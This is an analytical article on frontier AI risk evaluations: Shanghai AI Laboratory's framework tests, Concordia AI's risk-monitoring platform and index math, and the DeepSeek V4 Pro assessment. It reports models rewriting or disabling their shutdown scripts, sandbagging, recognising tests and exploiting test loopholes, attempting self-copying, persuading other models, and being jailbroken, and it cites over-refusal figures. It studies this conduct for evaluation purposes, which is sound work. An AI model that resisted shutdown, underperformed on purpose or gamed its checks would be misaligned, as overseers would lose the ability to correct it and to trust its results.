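Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score and xAI's Grok 4 the lowest, at 0.012. Models often exploited a single known flaw, but did worse when they had to find the vulnerable machines first. None completed the most complex attack chain. Some got into the first machine but failed to use it to reach the next.

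The firewall results contradict the accompanying text. Liu and colleagues wrote that no model had succeeded in any firewall challenge, but their table lists a score of 0.333 for three models, equivalent to one success in three. The overall scores include these successes, and without them Claude's would be about 0.269. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, has the same contradiction. A caption in the summary attributes the successes to models with reasoning capabilities, although the laboratory classifies one of them, MiniMax-M2.1, as a standard model. The text also names the wrong model as the weakest and refers to seven models where the table has ten. The most likely explanation is that some of the text dates from an earlier round of tests. If so, the table is more reliable, and three models got past a modern firewall at least once.

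The persuasion scores look more alarming. Models succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts to reverse another model's opinion and 65.3% to 94.4% of attempts to manipulate its vote. But the opinion test counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. The new experiments also used AI models as targets, and a model trained to be agreeable may be easier to persuade than a person.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the risk by training two small Qwen models on examples of how people resist persuasion. This cut the average shift in the models' opinions by 62% and 49%. The training makes a model harder to persuade, but it doesn't reduce a model's ability to manipulate people, which is what put most models in the yellow zone in 2025.

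A defensive cybersecurity experiment addressed its risk more directly by having one AI agent attack a system and report the flaws it found while another repaired them. After five rounds, the second agent had fixed 90% of the flaws without breaking the service. In a comparison where agents cooperated instead, up to 60% of cases ended with a fix that disrupted the service.

Other new tests examined how models can become less safe. Training a model on data with as little as 1% to 5% flawed examples made it more dishonest on unrelated subjects. AI agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes picked up unsafe habits, and explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe. The researchers also tested whether models would copy themselves under limited resources and repeated threats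 of termination.

The 2025 report's overview table gave a zone for each experiment it could classify. Version 1.5 has more detailed scores, but neither its corresponding table nor the web summary includes zones, so readers have less help interpreting the scores.

### From a benchmark score to a zone

The framework defines its lines by outcomes and scenarios, while benchmarks produce numbers, so someone has to decide which number shows that a scenario has become realistic. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by a "holistic judgment" across the dimensions instead of a separate test for each. This is sensible, since a fixed cut-off can give a false sense of precision, but it makes the decision hard for an outsider to reproduce.

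Liu and colleagues give no PACEbench score at which a model would cross the yellow line for cyber offense. An average score would be a poor basis for that threshold. A model that beat all three firewalls and failed everything else would score 0.2, well below Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it might be more worrying to anyone who relies on a firewall. It might be better to define the yellow line by specific tasks that a model must not be able to complete.

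Most of the benchmarks also measure only the enabling capability. The laboratory makes assumptions about the deployment environment and threat source, such as which tools the model gets and whether a human helps it. For example, it uses hacking challenges to estimate how much a model would help a human attacker, but an AI agent does the hacking. Comparing people's success with and without the model would measure that help more directly.

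A result of "not crossed" can therefore mean that a model has the capability but the testers did not find the right way to elicit it. PACEbench limited the agent to 80 steps on the simplest tasks and 150 on the others. The UK AI Security Institute's work on scaffolds suggests that better tools, more steps or more attempts could have raised the scores. The gap between measured and actual capability may be even wider for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, since an attacker can retrain it.

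Models may also hide what they can do by deliberately underperforming in tests. The 2025 report tested this as one of two behaviors under strategic deception, an area in which some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. If a model sometimes underperforms on purpose, its green results in other areas are less trustworthy. The laboratory reported each area separately, so the results for other areas did not reflect this doubt.

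For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory wrote that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and that firmer claims would need detailed threat modeling. The same caution would have suited its claim that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offense. It did call the boundaries preliminary, and according to the 2024 paper that introduced the yellow line, scientists still needed to agree on where to draw such lines. In 2026 Liu and colleagues acknowledged that standard benchmarks may underestimate a model's potential for cyberattacks.

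The finding that no model crossed a red line in 2025 is still useful evidence, particularly because the laboratory applied the same tests to Chinese and American models and reported unflattering results for both. But it covers only 18 models under one set of conditions, and it soon became outdated. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that multiple models on its monitoring platform had crossed a key threshold.

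## Concordia AI's platform for monitoring Chinese and American models

The August announcement was about the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a website where Concordia AI compares the risks of Chinese and American models. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the website is China's first third-party platform of this kind and uses benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model) and data analysis.

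Concordia launched the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025, aiming to fill two gaps it saw in existing evaluations. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but these follow no common standard and aren't independently verified. Outside evaluators tend to test models only once, so their results can't show whether risks are growing. The platform runs the same tests on many companies' models and tracks the results over time.

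The first report covered 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It also tracked Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan, xAI's Grok and the models of the Chinese developer MiniMax. It followed successive models from the same company, so readers could see whether they were becoming safer. The comparison covers only developers' own releases, not the many versions of open-weight models that other people have retrained, some of which have weaker safeguards than the originals.

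### What goes into the scores

The platform began with four domains: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first three are forms of misuse. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests were broader, covering seven areas that included persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

In each domain, Concordia uses some benchmarks to measure what a model can do and others to measure how well it refuses or avoids harmful behavior. The first report's main findings came from these:

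| Benchmark | Subject | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Cyber offense | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Capability |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Cyber offense | Exploiting software flaws | Capability |
| CyBench | Cyber offense | Hacking challenges | Capability |
| BioLP-Bench | Biology | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Capability |
| LAB-Bench | Biology | Cloning scenarios; understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability |
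| WMDP-Chem | Chemistry | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Capability |
| SciKnowEval, SOSBench-Bio | Biology | Refusing harmful requests | Safety |
| SOSBench-Chem | Chemistry | Refusing harmful requests | Safety |
| StrongReject | Jailbreaks | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety |
| MASK | Loss of control | Honesty | Safety |

Concordia uses MASK, which measures honesty, in its loss-of-control domain because it treats dishonesty as an early warning sign. A dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about its actions and intentions. A low score shows a tendency that could make a model hard to oversee. It doesn't show that the model has escaped anyone's control.

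The benchmarks produce different kinds of results, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Before combining them, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale, which is called normalization. For example, a model that knows nothing would get about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions by guessing, but 0% on hacking challenges. Averaging the raw percentages would give it credit for knowledge it lacks. The evaluator could subtract the guessing rate or express every result as a share of a human expert's score, but each method changes how much each benchmark contributes to the total.

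The Capability Score summarizes a model's results on the capability benchmarks in a domain, and the Safety Score does the same for the safety benchmarks. The Risk Index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety. The formula and weights can greatly affect the index, but Concordia's English summary of the first report gives neither and refers readers to the full report.

### How the formula can change the ranking

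Suppose Model A is capable and well guarded, with a Capability Score of 80 and a Safety Score of 90. Model B is weaker and poorly guarded, with scores of 50 and 40. These numbers and the rules below for combining them are invented.

One simple rule is to average a model's capability with its lack of safety, which is 100 minus the Safety Score. With equal weights, Model A gets (80 + 10) / 2 = 45 and Model B gets (50 + 60) / 2 = 55.

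Another rule treats safeguards as blocking part of a model's capability. If Model A's safeguards block 90% of its 80 capability points, 8 points remain. If Model B's safeguards block 40% of its 50 points, 30 remain. An evaluator who doubts the safeguards could assume they work only half as well as the Safety Score suggests, or that an attacker can remove them completely.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Riskier model |
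|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 45 | 55 | B |
| Average, 80% of the weight on capability | 66 | 52 | A |
| Safeguards work as measured | 8 | 30 | B |
| Safeguards work half as well as measured | 44 | 40 | A |
| Safeguards removed | 80 | 50 | A |

Under the averaging rule, the ranking changes when capability gets more than 62.5% of the weight. All five rules are defensible. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public might reasonably trust the safeguards, but someone worried about a skilled and patient attacker should discount them.

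The size of the difference also depends on the rule. When safeguards work as measured, Model B is almost four times as risky as Model A, but with equal weights it is only about a fifth riskier. A claim that one model's index is several times another's is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

Concordia's results suggest that its index gives safeguards considerable weight. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains, although both families included some of the report's most capable models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's later hacking tests, which measured capability alone, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the top. A reader who saw only one set of results might therefore think Claude the most dangerous model or among the safest, depending on whether they saw the hacking tests or the Risk Index.

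### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Concordia also picks out models using a method that doesn't depend on the weights. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. This frontier contains the worst combinations of capability and safety, whereas a Pareto frontier in economics usually contains the best available combinations.

Two more invented models extend the example. Model C scores 70 for capability and 60 for safety, and Model D scores 45 for capability and 55 for safety. Model A is on the frontier because no other model is more capable, and Model B is on it because no other model is less safe. Model C is also on it because the only more capable model, A, is safer. Model D is off the frontier because Model B is both more capable and less safe.

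If risk increases with capability and decreases with safety, the riskiest model will be on the frontier, whatever weights an evaluator gives the two. The frontier is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. But the most capable model will be on it however good its safeguards are, so being on the frontier does not show that a model is unusually dangerous.

Most of the models on the frontier in the first report were reasoning models. They had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores.

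### The 2025 baseline

The first report's main measure was the cumulative maximum Risk Index, the highest index of any model released so far. Over the previous year it rose by 31% for cyber offense, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

A cumulative maximum can never fall. If four successive models had indices of 40, 52, 45 and 41, the maximum would rise from 40 to 52 and stay there, even though the last two models were safer than the second. The maximum is a reasonable way to track misuse, since an attacker can choose the most useful model available. But it reveals little about the typical model, and a single badly guarded release can produce the whole increase. The percentages are also difficult to compare across domains, because a 50% rise from a low starting point may be smaller in absolute terms than a 17% rise from a high one.

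In a year, the best capability scores rose from 68.9 to 88.0 for cyberattack knowledge, from 55.4 to 91.7 for exploiting software flaws, and from 25.0 to 40.0 on the CyBench hacking challenges. The best models were much closer to a perfect score on knowledge and narrow tasks than on CyBench, whose challenges most resemble real hacking.

In biology, four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and two did better at cloning scenarios. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5, compared with 79 for human experts. Scores changed less in chemistry, where results on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly and differed little between models.

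Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the finding that capabilities were rising. The institute found that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 but began to complete expert-level ones in 2025, and that they outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Models also became more autonomous, with their success rate on hour-long software tasks rising from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Because the institute uses its own evaluations, Concordia's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to be the only reason its Capability Scores grew.

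The safeguards were uneven:

| Test | Models with strong results | Models with weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests, SciKnowEval | 40% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| Harmful biology requests, SOSBench-Bio | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry requests, SOSBench-Chem | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
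| Jailbreaks, StrongReject | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty, MASK | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Both biology benchmarks measure refusals, but 40% of models did well on SciKnowEval and only 15% on SOSBench-Bio. Biological safeguards would have looked mediocre if Concordia had used only the first, and very poor if it had used only the second. Using several benchmarks makes the Safety Score depend less on which ones are chosen, although the evaluator still has to decide how much each should count.

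The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that xAI's framework for loss of control requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. This is a lenient standard for a system that people need to be able to oversee, but if an honesty score of 50 on the platform corresponds to that rate, almost a third of the models would have failed it.

### Differences between model families

Risk stayed low in every domain for the GPT and Claude families. Cyber, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then declined for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply, as did Hunyuan's biological risk.

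These results don't divide neatly by country. The two families with consistently low risk are American, but so is Grok, and three of the four Chinese families named in these trends had become less risky in the misuse domains. A company's choices about safety training probably explain more than its nationality does. The declines show that a developer can reduce the measured risk of its models within about a year, even while the highest measured risk in the industry rises.

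Western comparisons give similar results for Claude. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model at the time, with the lowest score on the AI Dashboard's risk index. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, a benchmark of safeguards against national security and public safety risks, tested older models and also ranked a Claude model ahead of one from DeepSeek. Unlike the platform's Safety Score, *FORTRESS* separately measures over-refusal, which is how often a model turns down legitimate requests. Its risk and over-refusal scores are both out of 100, and lower is better.

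| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, the less risky ones refused more legitimate requests. A good refusal score may therefore partly reflect general caution rather than skill at recognizing danger. Because the platform's refusal benchmarks count only harmful requests, a developer could improve its score by making its model less useful.

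### Open-weight and proprietary models

Most of the very best models in the first report were proprietary. Across the wider group, open-weight and proprietary models had similar capability and safety, except on biological risk, where open-weight models "score notably lower". Concordia doesn't specify in its summary whether this means lower capability, which would make the open-weight models less dangerous, or lower safety, which would make them more dangerous.

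Concordia's own later work weakens the finding of similar safety. Tse and colleagues noted in November 2026 that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. They also cited evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

A Safety Score of 90 can therefore mean different things for proprietary and open-weight models. An attacker has to get past a proprietary model's safeguards on every attempt. An open-weight model's score describes the version on the developer's page, but a single person can remove the safeguards and share the result. In the invented example, Model A without its safeguards would go from the lowest risk in the table to the highest. Publishing a second Risk Index for each open-weight model, calculated as if its safeguards were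 gone, would be more informative.

### The report for the first quarter of 2026

Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 on May 29. Its main finding was that risk trends were "splitting apart", as safeguards against misuse had improved while safety in the loss-of-control domain had stagnated.

The improvement addressed one of the main weaknesses of 2025, when many models complied with harmful biology and chemistry requests. Developers know fairly well how to reduce misuse by training a model to refuse recognizable kinds of request and adding filters. Honesty is harder to train this way because there is no list of forbidden topics, and a model can learn to give answers that only look honest. This may explain why the trends diverged, but there are other possible explanations, such as a change in which models Concordia tested.

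If Model A's Safety Score stayed the same while its capability rose, its Risk Index would rise under any of the rules above. In the misuse domains, better safeguards could offset some or all of the growth in capability. The loss-of-control domain had no such offset, and it already had the largest increase in 2025.

### Version 2.0 and the severalfold rise

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It described the results on August 12 under the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

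This change is much larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report. The models had improved since then, but the platform had also changed. Neither the headline nor the subtitle separates the two effects, so the share due to each is unknown. The earlier results help show what is plausible.

New models alone could hardly have produced a severalfold rise in capability on the three original cyber benchmarks. The best scores in the first report already averaged about 73 out of 100, so perfect scores would have raised that average by only 37%.

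A drop in safety could have had a larger effect. Under the rule that assumes safeguards work as measured, Model A's index would triple, from 8 to 24, if its Safety Score fell from 90 to 70. But Concordia had reported in May that misuse safeguards were improving, so a sudden fall across several domains two months later would be surprising. One new model with poor safeguards could still have raised the maximum.

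Harder benchmarks could also explain the rise. Suppose the best score on an old benchmark goes from 80 to 90, an increase of an eighth. On a harder benchmark, the same two models might score 10 and 40, a fourfold increase. Both would accurately measure the same progress. A platform that replaces nearly saturated tests with harder ones will therefore tend to report larger multiples, and the progress may be real.

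To separate the effects, Concordia would need to score older and newer models with both methods, as in this invented example:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest older model | 20 | 40 |
| Riskiest newer model | 30 | 80 |

The newer model is 1.5 times as risky as the older one under the old method and twice as risky under the new method. Comparing the old report with the new one would show a fourfold rise, from 20 to 80, because the method also changed.

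If Concordia's headline compares version 2.0 with earlier reports, the new method probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise. If Concordia instead recalculated the older models' indices, the whole rise comes from newer models, though its size still depends on the new scale. In either case, the 2025 percentages and the 2026 multiples do not belong on one trend line.

The headline doesn't specify the threshold, either. It could be a value on the platform's own index, or one of the yellow or red lines in the framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Crossing a yellow line would be only an early warning, much less serious than crossing a red one. The announcement is a good reason to examine the models involved, but weak evidence on its own that any of them had become intolerably dangerous.

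### Western benchmarks and their limits

Most of the platform's benchmarks come from Western researchers and are in English. Western evaluators already know these tests (xAI, for example, uses MASK) and can compare the results with their own. However, a Safety Score from English tests provides little evidence about how well a model's safeguards work in Chinese, the language in which many users of Chinese models will write.

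Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, so that a model memorizes the answers and looks more capable than it is. Concordia AI checked for this problem, called contamination, in its November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It described the checks as part of that assessment, so they may not apply to every model on the platform.

Saturation is a more immediate problem. Once the best models score around 90, a benchmark can hardly measure further progress. Saturation can even make risk appear to fall, because if a model's capability keeps growing while its score is stuck near 100, any improvement in its safeguards will lower the index. CyBench was the least saturated of the three cyber benchmarks in 2025, with a best score of 40, so it was probably the most informative for comparing the strongest models.

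### Refusals and restricted access

Refusals can lower a model's Risk Index in two ways. They reduce its Capability Score if the scoring counts them as wrong answers, and the same caution raises its Safety Score. If Model A refused half of the capability questions it could have answered, its measured capability would fall from 80 to 40, and a developer or regulator might conclude that it had little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract.

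This raises a question about the low indices of GPT and Claude models, which resist jailbreaks unusually well. Refusals cannot have hidden all their capability in biology, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the top performers, but the effect could be larger in other domains. When Concordia AI later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, it checked its test logs for refusals of capability tasks. If the platform published the refusal rate next to each Capability Score, readers could judge the size of the problem.

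An evaluator who compares models from 15 developers also has to rely largely on public interfaces. The evaluator therefore tests each model together with any filters the provider has added, and can't always tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request. The provider may also change the filters between reports, so a model's Safety Score could improve without any change to the model.

For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend that evaluators go beyond testing inputs and outputs by getting full access to the weights and simulating attacks that retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They also recommend that developers retest a model after any important change to its training, tools or form of release. Concordia could do some of this for open-weight models on the platform, but running such attacks on every model for each report would be expensive. For proprietary models,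 it would need the developers' cooperation.

### Behavior that depends on the test

Loss-of-control results may be especially sensitive to small details. Fangcun AI, another evaluator in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through its public interface in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure was 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

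The first figure shows how the model behaves without the instruction, and the second shows that this simple precaution works most of the time. A single safety score that used only one figure or averaged the two would hide how much the instruction helps, which is the most practical finding. A platform that tracks models over time also has to keep the wording of its prompts constant, since a small edit could look like a large change in the models.

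Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed aware of being tested, and Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. If newer models recognize tests more often and behave better when they do, Safety Scores could rise over time without the models becoming safer in ordinary use. Concordia looked for evaluation awareness in its DeepSeek assessment, but correcting a score for it is much harder than detecting it.

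### An index is not a probability

The Risk Index has no natural unit, so an index of 60 does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of causing harm or is twice as dangerous as a model with an index of 30. To estimate how much a model would help an attacker, evaluators need something closer to the threat simulations that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Even then, they would need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how well the defenses would work.

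Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory considers who might misuse a model and where people will deploy it, whereas the platform mainly measures the model itself. The platform is best suited to comparisons, such as whether a new model is riskier than its predecessor on the same tests.

The platform is also less informative about whether releasing a model changes the overall risk. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each open-weight release with the tools and models already available, because a model that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. They criticize most evaluations for still not doing this systematically. The platform already holds many of the results needed for this comparison, because it scores older and newer models together.

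The cumulative maximum can't show another danger they identify, that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If ten companies each released a model just below the current maximum, the maximum would not move, but an attacker would have ten more models to try, each with different safeguards.

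## The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned

Concordia AI can compare models on its monitoring platform without any developer's help. In 2026, DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia to test one of its models in depth, and on November 25 Concordia published the results as a systemic risk assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Here "systemic risk" means severe harm from a highly capable model, including misuse and loss of control. This is broader than the term's meaning in Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

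DeepSeek had previously disclosed very little about such risks. According to the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, the South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation, but its scope and timing remained unknown. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek an F overall and for risk assessment. 范 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that most companies that had commissioned outside safety audits by then were American. A detailed public report from an outside evaluator was therefore a considerable change for DeepSeek.

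### The model and the tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on August 13, 2026, to replace a preview version from April. Customers could use it through the company's app, website and application programming interface (API), according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek posted the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face the same day, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). The MIT license lets anyone download, change and redistribute them.

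The assessment is 84 pages long and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure dangerous capabilities, 13 measure how the model tends to behave, and seven measure how well it resists attacks. Four of the five risk domains are the same as on the platform: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The fifth is harmful manipulation.

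Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails. The tests with guardrails approximate using a hosted service that has filters, and the tests without them approximate downloading the weights and running the model unfiltered. Comparing the results helps to separate the model's own safety from the protection that filters add.

Concordia also compared the model with the April version, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424, and with three competitors: GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai. By the time the assessment appeared, OpenAI had stronger models than GPT 5.6 Sol. This doesn't affect the conclusion that DeepSeek's model was behind the best proprietary ones, since a newer competitor would only have widened the gap. But the comparison doesn't reliably show how large the gap was in November, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI's newer models were safer.

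### Results in the five domains

Concordia AI concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and the best open-weight models in all five domains. It also found the model substantially safer than its predecessor. Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and biological tasks.

| Domain | Main finding | Limit or comparison |
|---|---|---|
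| Cyber offense | Can help users find and exploit software flaws | Cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Exceeds human baselines on some benchmarks | May lower knowledge barriers for only certain tasks |
| Chemical risks | Has substantial chemistry knowledge | Behind the strongest tested models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor | Still clearly worse at this than the other models |
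| Loss of control | Rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant unguarded cases and 12% of guarded ones | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In cyber offense, the model had the most trouble with complex attacks that required a long series of actions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking tests had found the same weakness in other models. This weakness reduces the risk from an AI agent acting alone more than the risk from a skilled person using the model as an assistant, because that person can plan the attack and give the model only the parts it does well.

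Concordia's statement that the model "cannot" complete an attack is also a little stronger than a test can support, because someone with better tools or more attempts might get further. Le Monde Informatique says more cautiously that the tests did not demonstrate this ability.

The biological tasks of most concern were troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Both have legitimate uses. Some models on Concordia's platform had already outperformed human experts at troubleshooting in 2025. Doing well on these tasks doesn't show that a model could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon, because some stages depend on materials, equipment and manual skill.

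The August model was less able than the April one to manipulate people covertly, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also less willing to argue for harmful positions, though it still did worse than its competitors on this measure. Both changes reduce risk, but the second may matter more for open-weight users, because an openly persuasive message can do harm even if readers know that its author wants to persuade them.

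### Jailbreaks and guardrails

Under adaptive jailbreak attacks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each refusal to adjust the next attempt. This is closer to what a determined person would do than trying a fixed list of jailbreaks, which tests only whether the developer has dealt with known tricks.

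The scale ends at 100, so a fall of 65 points leaves a score of at most 35, and even the smallest fall leaves no more than about 60. A model that looked very safe in the ordinary tests could therefore have looked mediocre or poor when someone tried seriously to get past its training.

Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. If these gains and the earlier drops are on the same scale, guardrails did not fully offset the attacks in every domain. In the domain with the 18.2-point gain, the attacks had lowered the score by at least 40 points, so it remained about 22 points or more below its level before the attacks. In biology, the guardrails may have restored nearly all the lost points.

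In the tests, the model with its guardrails on was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That comparison is useful to a business choosing between hosted services but much less relevant to someone who runs the weights privately, because DeepSeek's filters are separate software on its servers and do not come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek's December 3 policy on systemic risk.

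### Why a less capable model can be riskier to release

Concordia's main message to developers is that a deployed model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk. An attacker needs a model good enough for a particular job, and capability beyond that makes little difference. A criminal who wants to exploit a known flaw in a company's website gets more help from a model that can do it and rarely refuses than from a more capable one that blocks the request and reports the account.

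Open weights make this problem worse, because users can run the model without the guardrails and the developer cannot see what they are doing or close their accounts. If someone finds a serious weakness, the developer can improve the next version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

There is still a good argument that releasing DeepSeek's model adds little to the risk, because Concordia found at least one more capable open-weight model in each domain that attackers could use instead. But the argument works only if the stronger model is as cheap, as easy to run and as poorly protected as DeepSeek's. Showing that the release made no difference would require a further comparison of all the models with their safeguards removed.

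DeepSeek's December policy depends partly on the same question, because it compares a new model in each domain with the strongest open-weight model and with leading proprietary ones. Models in the lowest tier, L1, can go through the standard release procedure. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, L1 is for models less capable than the strongest open-weight model. Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been in L1 in every domain the policy covers, despite its weak resistance to jailbreaks.

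The policy does take safeguards into account. DeepSeek says it will test, without the service's guardrails, every model whose weights it intends to release, and will approve online use and the release of weights separately. How much protection this gives will depend on whether a poor test result can stop the release of a model that is less capable than its rivals.

### Checks on the results

Concordia checked its benchmarks and audited its evaluation logs for four problems that can arise in a test without anyone interfering with it.

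| Problem | What happens | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the questions or answers during training | Capability looks too high |
| Refusal of capability tasks | The model could do a task but declines | Capability looks too low |
| Unintended shortcuts | The model gets the answer without solving the problem | Capability usually looks too high |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognizes a test and may change its behavior | Safety can look too high or too low |

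The errors can partly cancel out. If a model memorized some biology answers but refused to answer an equal number of biology questions, its total score would look right even though the evaluator had misjudged both groups. Checking for each problem separately is therefore better than checking whether the final score seems plausible.

Concordia reported two of these problems in its summary. The model often recognized when it was being tested for shutdown resistance or for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues a goal its users did not intend. It also showed some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment, although Concordia found few clear examples.

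A model that takes such shortcuts by looking for weaknesses in its test environment is using skills that also matter in cyber offense, and is doing something its evaluators did not intend. Removing the affected answers would give a cleaner measure of its ability in biology or programming, but would also discard evidence about its behavior.

The summary gives no results from the contamination and refusal checks. Publishing a figure for each would help readers, especially the refusal rate on capability tests. If the model refused more of these tasks than its competitors did, the conclusion that it is less capable than they are could understate its capabilities.

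### The shutdown test

News coverage focused on the shutdown result. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a task in an environment that contained a script for switching it off once the task was done. Evaluators checked whether the model disabled the script. In one case, it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and then kept working.

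This test measures what the model tends to do when it can reach its own off switch. A sensible operator would put the switch out of the model's reach, so the result doesn't mean that DeepSeek's model could escape from a well-designed system. Concordia also found only limited ability in self-replication and long-term covert action. Faisal reports that the researchers warned against treating the behavior as evidence of intent. A model trained to finish tasks may remove the script simply because it interferes with the task.

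The rate of resistance fell sharply with guardrails, from 40% to 12%, but the drop may reflect the filters more than the model. If a filter stops a response in which the model is about to edit the script, the run counts as a success for the guarded system, even though the model's own behavior hasn't changed. The guarded system's behavior may be all that matters for a hosted service, but a person running the weights alone would still have the model that resisted in 40% of cases.

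The public summary doesn't include the number of cases, and a small number would make both rates uncertain. Suppose there were 25 cases in each condition, with 10 rewritten scripts without guardrails and three with them. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 23% to 59% and 4% to 30%, which overlap. With 200 cases in each condition and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to about 33% to 47% and 8% to 17%, and the benefit of guardrails would be clear.

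Evaluation awareness is a bigger difficulty. According to Faisal, the model showed signs of it in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. The table below shows three hypothetical breakdowns of 100 runs, of which 80 show awareness and 40 end in a rewritten script. Each breakdown fits both published percentages if those percentages refer to the same runs.

| Possible pattern | Scripts rewritten in 80 aware runs | Scripts rewritten in 20 other runs |
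|---|---|---|
| Only when aware | 40 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| No difference | 32 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| Mostly when unaware | 20 (25%) | 20 (100%) |

In the first pattern, the model resists shutdown only when it recognizes a test, perhaps because it treats the scenario as a puzzle or fiction. The behavior might then be rare in ordinary use. In the last pattern, recognizing a test makes the model behave better, and the true rate of resistance is much higher than 40%. The two totals alone are not enough to tell these patterns apart.

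Publishing the rate separately for runs with and without signs of awareness would help but not settle the matter, because a model can recognize a test without showing it, and the 20 other runs might differ in other ways. Repeating the test in more realistic settings would be better, because it could show whether resistance changes as awareness falls.

Concordia treats the result as an early warning rather than a direct guide to real-world behavior, which seems right. Fangcun AI's test of a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, provides some support, since that model disabled shutdown software at almost the same rate after a warning. But V4.1 Flash also often seemed aware of being tested, so both results have the same weakness. Fangcun also found that an explicit instruction nearly eliminated the behavior, which is probably more useful to anyone deploying either model than the similarity between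 the rates.

### What the terms secure

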